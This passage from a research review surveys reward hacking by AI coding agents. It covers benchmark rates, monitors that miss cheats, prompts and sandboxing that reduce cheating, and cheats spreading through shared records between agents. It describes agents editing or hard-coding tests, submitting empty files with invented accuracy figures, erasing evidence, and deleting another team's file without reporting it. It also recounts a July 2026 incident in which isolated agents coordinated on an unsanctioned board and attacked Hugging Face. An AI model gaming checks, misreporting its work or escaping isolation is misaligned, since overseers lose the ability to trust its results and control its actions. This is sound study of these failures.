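Zhong and colleagues tried the second remedy by restoring the original tests before scoring. This worked especially well against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests. It did not stop agents that hard-coded the expected outputs.

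Agents can also ignore a limit without changing it. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that an internal OpenAI model was told to use particular software for a task, but did the task without it and added code to erase the evidence. This instruction was explicit, unlike the AI Scientist's time limit.

### How often finished agents take shortcuts

An agent under evaluation usually receives no reward for its score. METR therefore treats the shortcuts an agent takes in METR's tests as evidence of what the agent learned during training, when graders did reward it.

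METR found shortcuts in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Shortcuts were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually took a shortcut in every run. METR suggests three possible reasons for the higher rate: the agent could read the whole scoring function, the tasks were harder, and different software connected the model to its tools. Because the two sets differ in all three ways, comparing them doesn't reveal how much each difference contributed. METR may also have missed more shortcuts on HCAST, where it relied on another model to pick out suspicious runs, than on the three kinds of RE-Bench task where it had seen shortcuts and read every run.

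Zhong and colleagues changed the tests so that no program that followed the written specification could pass them. In one problem, the specification implied that a function should return 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the agents to follow the specification and to stop if the tests contradicted it. An agent that obeyed would score zero, so the researchers could count every pass as a shortcut without having to judge whether it was a clever solution.

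The researchers altered 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software and 103 programming contest problems. On the software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. Contradictory tests are harder to cheat because hard-coding a single output is not enough. On contest problems with one wrong value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

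These rates come from tasks that agents could not complete honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead used tasks with honest solutions, such as training a model on cleaned data, searching logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Thaman recorded every command and file access, and scored success and shortcuts separately. Among 13 models, the shortcut rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. The most common shortcut was skipping required work. In one run, R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that the program never opened the trained model. R1-Zero then submitted an empty file as the model, along with made-up accuracy figures.

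More recent rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched on December 1, 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The table also uses figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian.

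| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a score of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24.

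The tracker's definition covers more than test-editing, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% can't be compared with GPT-5's 76% on impossible tasks. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent reshaped the environment in a way that helped its own task and damaged another team's, which Kirsh would not count as an improvement. It did not tamper with any measurement, since the space really was free.

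Most such rates are probably too low. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calls its figures lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss cases. When Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models transcripts of known cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. In one case, the monitor accepted an agent's explanation that it had matched a faulty test to keep the program compatible with older versions.

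### Instructions, access and a way to stop

Telling agents not to cheat has had uneven results. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when briefly instructed to implement the specification without modifying the tests. A stricter version told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to write code to fit it. GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the software tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

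METR added various instructions to one research task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned a shortcut in most runs. Even when the prompt said the task would help scientists and had real consequences, o3 planned a shortcut in 14 of 20 runs. It is unlikely that o3 misunderstood what the user wanted, because when METR showed it one of its own plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

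In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested prompts on 22 models and 23 hacking exercises, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. When the prompt contained no warning, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, often by looking up published solutions. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs. However, four models cheated more under that prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

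Giving the agent another way to finish may reduce cheating more than forbidding it does. Zhong and colleagues normally made agents try again after a failed submission, but in one variant the agent could end the run by flagging the task for a human. With this option, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory software tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Some of the earlier cheating apparently happened because the agents had to keep submitting something. Averaged over all models, repeated attempts raised honest success on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

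Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance but prevented only cheating by editing them. Thaman combined four measures: removing unneeded files, randomising file names and intermediate values, checking each step, and moving the grader out of the agent's reach. Each measure alone cut the rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. All four together cut it to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after).

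### Training and longer tasks

Two of the models Thaman tested, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate examples and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. This fits the findings of experiments on training with flawed graders, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman does not attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

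The gap is large enough to survive the small samples. Each model had about 275 scored runs, so V3's rate represents one or two shortcuts and R1-Zero's about 38. Finer comparisons are less trustworthy. (Thaman also reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 on each of the four types of task. With roughly 70 runs of each type, a single shortcut would already be 1.4%.)

Thaman also chained steps together so that each needed the results of the one before. Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to four, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. The suggested reason is that an agent can check its own work in the first four steps, but the grader scores the fifth on data the agent never sees.

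Longer chains give an agent more chances to take a shortcut, which explains part of any such rise. An agent with a 2% chance of taking a shortcut at each step will take at least one in 7.8% of four-step chains and 9.6% of five-step chains, even if it finds the later steps no harder. This would produce a smooth increase rather than a jump. But there were only five chains of each length per model, or 65 of each length in total, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains. A jump based on so few cases could easily be chance.

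### Do agents take shortcuts because the task is too hard?

It would be natural to expect an agent to reshape its task when it can't do the task as set. Thaman tested something close to this by making harder versions of the same tasks, with two to ten times as much data, more misleading files and tighter limits on time and memory. The available shortcuts stayed the same. None of the 13 models took fewer shortcuts on the harder versions, and the published rates went up for all of them:

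| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The increases for the two most honest models could be due to chance, but the pattern across all 13 models almost certainly isn't. Thaman also saw R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 trying to change the constraints of a task, especially in the harder versions, where tighter limits would make such changes more useful.

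However, the agents could still solve the harder tasks honestly. Honest successes took a median of 23 tool calls (single commands or file operations) on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones, so the work had roughly doubled. That can be enough to make a shortcut the better choice. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly 95% of the time on both kinds of task, a shortcut passes 80% of the time and takes two calls, and the agent scores 1 for passing, minus 0.01 per call. On a standard task, honest work averages 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83 and the shortcut 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. On a harder task, honest work averages only 0.95 − 0.23 = 0.72, so the shortcut now scores higher, although the agent is as capable as before.

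There is also direct evidence that agents take shortcuts on tasks they are able to do. One of Thaman's tasks, finding certain entries in a large log, takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed nearby files, found an index that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. When Thaman removed the index, o3 solved the task honestly. The result with the combined safeguards also suggests that shortcuts did not mostly make up for missing skill. If they had, blocking them should have lowered the success rate by several points, but it barely changed. This evidence is weaker, because some shortcuts, such as the invented accuracy figures, would have failed the hidden grading anyway.

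Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy software tasks than on those of hard ones, the opposite of what the difficulty explanation predicts. But the study's cheating rate counts only shortcuts that worked, and even a dishonest solution may require understanding a large program first. If agents tried to cheat on 60% of easy tasks and succeeded 90% of the time, the measured rate would be 54%. If they tried on 80% of hard tasks and succeeded half the time, it would be 40%, even though they tried more often. The result therefore doesn't show that difficulty makes agents more honest, but it does suggest that cheating on these tasks takes some skill, which GenProg didn't need to delete files.

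The impossible tasks also separate doing the job from passing the tests, which usually go together. An agent could often have fixed the fault that the specification described and then reported that the tests were wrong, but it couldn't have passed them honestly. An agent that hard-codes an output may therefore be able to do the job, and is hard-coding to get a score it can't get otherwise.

Difficulty and a reason to score well do not seem to be enough by themselves to cause cheating like the models'. People who tried METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated that way. METR adds that people have easier ways to cheat, and that a few started their clocks late, which changes a constraint without any programming.

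So agents take shortcuts even on tasks they have the skill to solve, and they probably take more when honest work takes longer or is less certain to succeed. To measure the two effects separately, researchers could first give agents each task with every known shortcut blocked, then restore the shortcuts and compare how often the agents cheat on the tasks they had solved and the ones they hadn't. The tracker's rates don't separate these effects. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have the seven lowest rates, but they are also among the most capable, so they may cheat less because the scenarios are easy for them or because their developers trained them not to.

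## Groups of agents that pass shortcuts to one another

When one GenProg variant deleted the files of correct answers, its competitors got full marks too. Coding agents that work in groups share much more than answer files, since they read each other's programs, notes and test results. Whatever one agent leaves behind can become part of the next agent's task. As in ecological inheritance, the change affects agents that did nothing to make it, but here agents mostly pass on information.

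*Stigmergy* is coordination through traces left in shared surroundings. Biologists first used the term for the way termites build nests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the equivalents for language models, including shared documents, code repositories and task queues.

### How one agent's note becomes another's environment

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to store notes. The instructions described the storage as a convenience for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents.

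Two of the agents each had half of a problem. In one run, the first could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, but had to multiply this by a number it could not calculate. The second had that number, 39, but not the 34. Each saved its half in the storage under the name used in its task. When they looked at the storage again, each found an entry named for the half it lacked, read it and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

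In two versions of this experiment, built separately by two researchers, both agents in the pair succeeded in 49 and 47 of 50 runs when they shared storage, and in none when each agent had its own. The result also depended on agents checking their workspace a second time. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries fell from 50 to 1.

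Agents did not trust everything they found. In the same run, a third agent, whose note had been overwritten with the number 77, decided that 77 was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52.

### One cheat in a shared record

A trace can also show another agent how to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. That total counts an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid fixed each design and analysis in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

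The problems came from *ImpossibleBench*, and each had one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to change the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A typical cheat returned the value that the faulty test expected.

Agents in teams could open a record of the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. A program had to pass the faulty test to be accepted, so correct code was always labelled "rejected".

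Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions, not from having teammates. The sentence explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave it to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

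94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the record's effect. The teams produced the records themselves, so the honest ones would tend to come from problems that gave agents less reason or opportunity to cheat.

Experiments in which Vaid wrote the record avoid this difficulty, because every group worked on the same problems. When Vaid added one accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

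### Does rejecting the cheat help?

These results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No record, but the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A cheat labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat with no label and no sentence about acceptance | 64% |
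| The same, with an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 21% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, with a warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why the label matters and why the sentence about acceptance was enough to start some agents cheating. A cheat in the record also supplies a method, which would explain why most agents copied one even when it was labeled rejected. Agents could confirm that the rejected program passed the visible tests by running them.

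The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. It is hard to tell how many of the 59 were copying, because Vaid describes no comparison group for this experiment, and in the others the cheating rate among agents who saw no example ranged from 0% to 44%, depending on the instructions.

Warnings worked best when they came early. When a record of six teammates included one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. A warning had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat, and a note placed in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

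### New problems and larger networks

Vaid next gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. These agents still had the first problem in their conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not pass through the notes.

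To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others submitted honest code. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

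Copying cannot explain all of this. In the first of those rounds, at most six of the 191 remaining agents in a network, or 3%, could see the planted cheat, so most of the 11% must have started cheating for another reason. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. This suggests that honest failures can also encourage cheating, perhaps by showing that correct code doesn't pass.

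Cheating also depended on the problem. On the other problem used in the networks, all 3,055 submissions followed the rules. This weakens the comparison between 44% and 2%, because agents working on a problem that encourages cheating will tend to have cheating neighbours whether or not they copy one another.

### When a cheat spreads and when it fades

In most ordinary programming work, correct code can pass the tests. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, show why this matters. Suppose each agent sees *k* programs that passed, and a small share *x* of passing programs are cheats. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is then about *kx*. If an agent that sees one cheat produces a working cheat with probability θ, and agents otherwise pass honestly with probability *u*, the next share of cheats is approximately

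new *x* = (*k*θ/*u*) × *x*

When cheating is rare, it spreads if *k*θ/*u* is above 1 and fades if the ratio is below 1, where *u* is the honest success rate. With invented values of *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.63 at an honest success rate of 80%, so cheating fades, and 1.67 at 30%, so it spreads. Honest successes make cheats a smaller share of the pool that later agents copy from, much as correct solutions reduce a shortcut's influence in training.

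In Vaid's experiments honest code never passed, so the shared record had no accepted honest solutions to offset the cheats. The experiments show that the contents of a shared record can cause cheating, but the cheating rates are probably much higher than they would be where most tests are right. Hu and colleagues' formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example, but Vaid's agents sometimes did.

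Hu and colleagues also tested whether cheating spreads. They trained small models until they cheated, then showed the programs those models wrote to 14 other models as examples from a teammate. Given five examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73%, while Claude Opus 5 cheated in 16% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. Vaid found nearly the opposite pattern, with OpenAI's models copying and the one Claude model refusing, so neither study supports a general ranking of companies.

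Copying also didn't always stay low. When GPT-5.5 had ten examples, failed at first and then received feedback, it cheated in about 25% of cases. Having a separate model review each program blocked most cheats but also some genuine solutions.

### The July 2026 incident

Agents can also build their own shared environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

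Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, like the tasks in Vaid's experiments. They worked together to find ways to pass anyway, which led to the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check.

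Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is the reverse of free riding. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part.

That figure doesn't measure how much the board changed the agents' behaviour, because agents often found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, and there was no similar group without a board for comparison. METR's investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The incident still shows that agents can start sharing shortcuts without a researcher planting the first one, and at a much larger scale than in Vaid's networks.

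### When shared traces improve honest work

The same kind of sharing can help agents do a task properly. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let identical agents share files, a log of findings and a list of scores. On a set of 25 puzzle games, teams of three solved as many as the best of 13 independent agents, and teams of five solved as many as the best of 33. A single agent failed one game in all 64 attempts, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time.

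In another task, three agents wrote a program to pack irregular shapes into a small rectangle. The first suggested placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its version was too slow to help much. The second rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made a more thorough search fast enough to use. The third also counted contact with the walls. Their final score was 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working alone and a previous record of 0.894.

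Sharing takes time and effort, so it isn't always worthwhile. Independent agents did better than communicating ones when computing budgets were small. In two of the puzzle games, a team of five that had to split one agent's budget did worse than a single agent with all of it. Two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones on a set of computer tasks where the agents could not reliably tell which partial solution was better.

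A record of failures can be useful too. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), agents improving the training of a language model kept a shared log of experiments and a list of dead ends. They needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single-agent system 65.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a less clear benefit. In a search for software flaws, 45 agents with a shared forum built their own tools, specialised and found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. But the group also searched more widely, and the two were similarly efficient in the areas both searched. In another experiment, over half the agents in a group chose one of the same two kinds of project, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other.

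Park and colleagues told agents to adopt a teammate's approach only if its measured result was clearly better. This rule spreads good work when the measurement is sound, but it would spread cheats if the test were faulty. For one task, shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits, they kept the test images and answers out of the agents' reach and measured each submission separately. The team of agents produced a program of 1,957 bytes, while the best of the independent agents produced one of 3,160. Vaid recommends a similar safeguard for shared records, where a system would label a program as accepted only after it had passed hidden tests.
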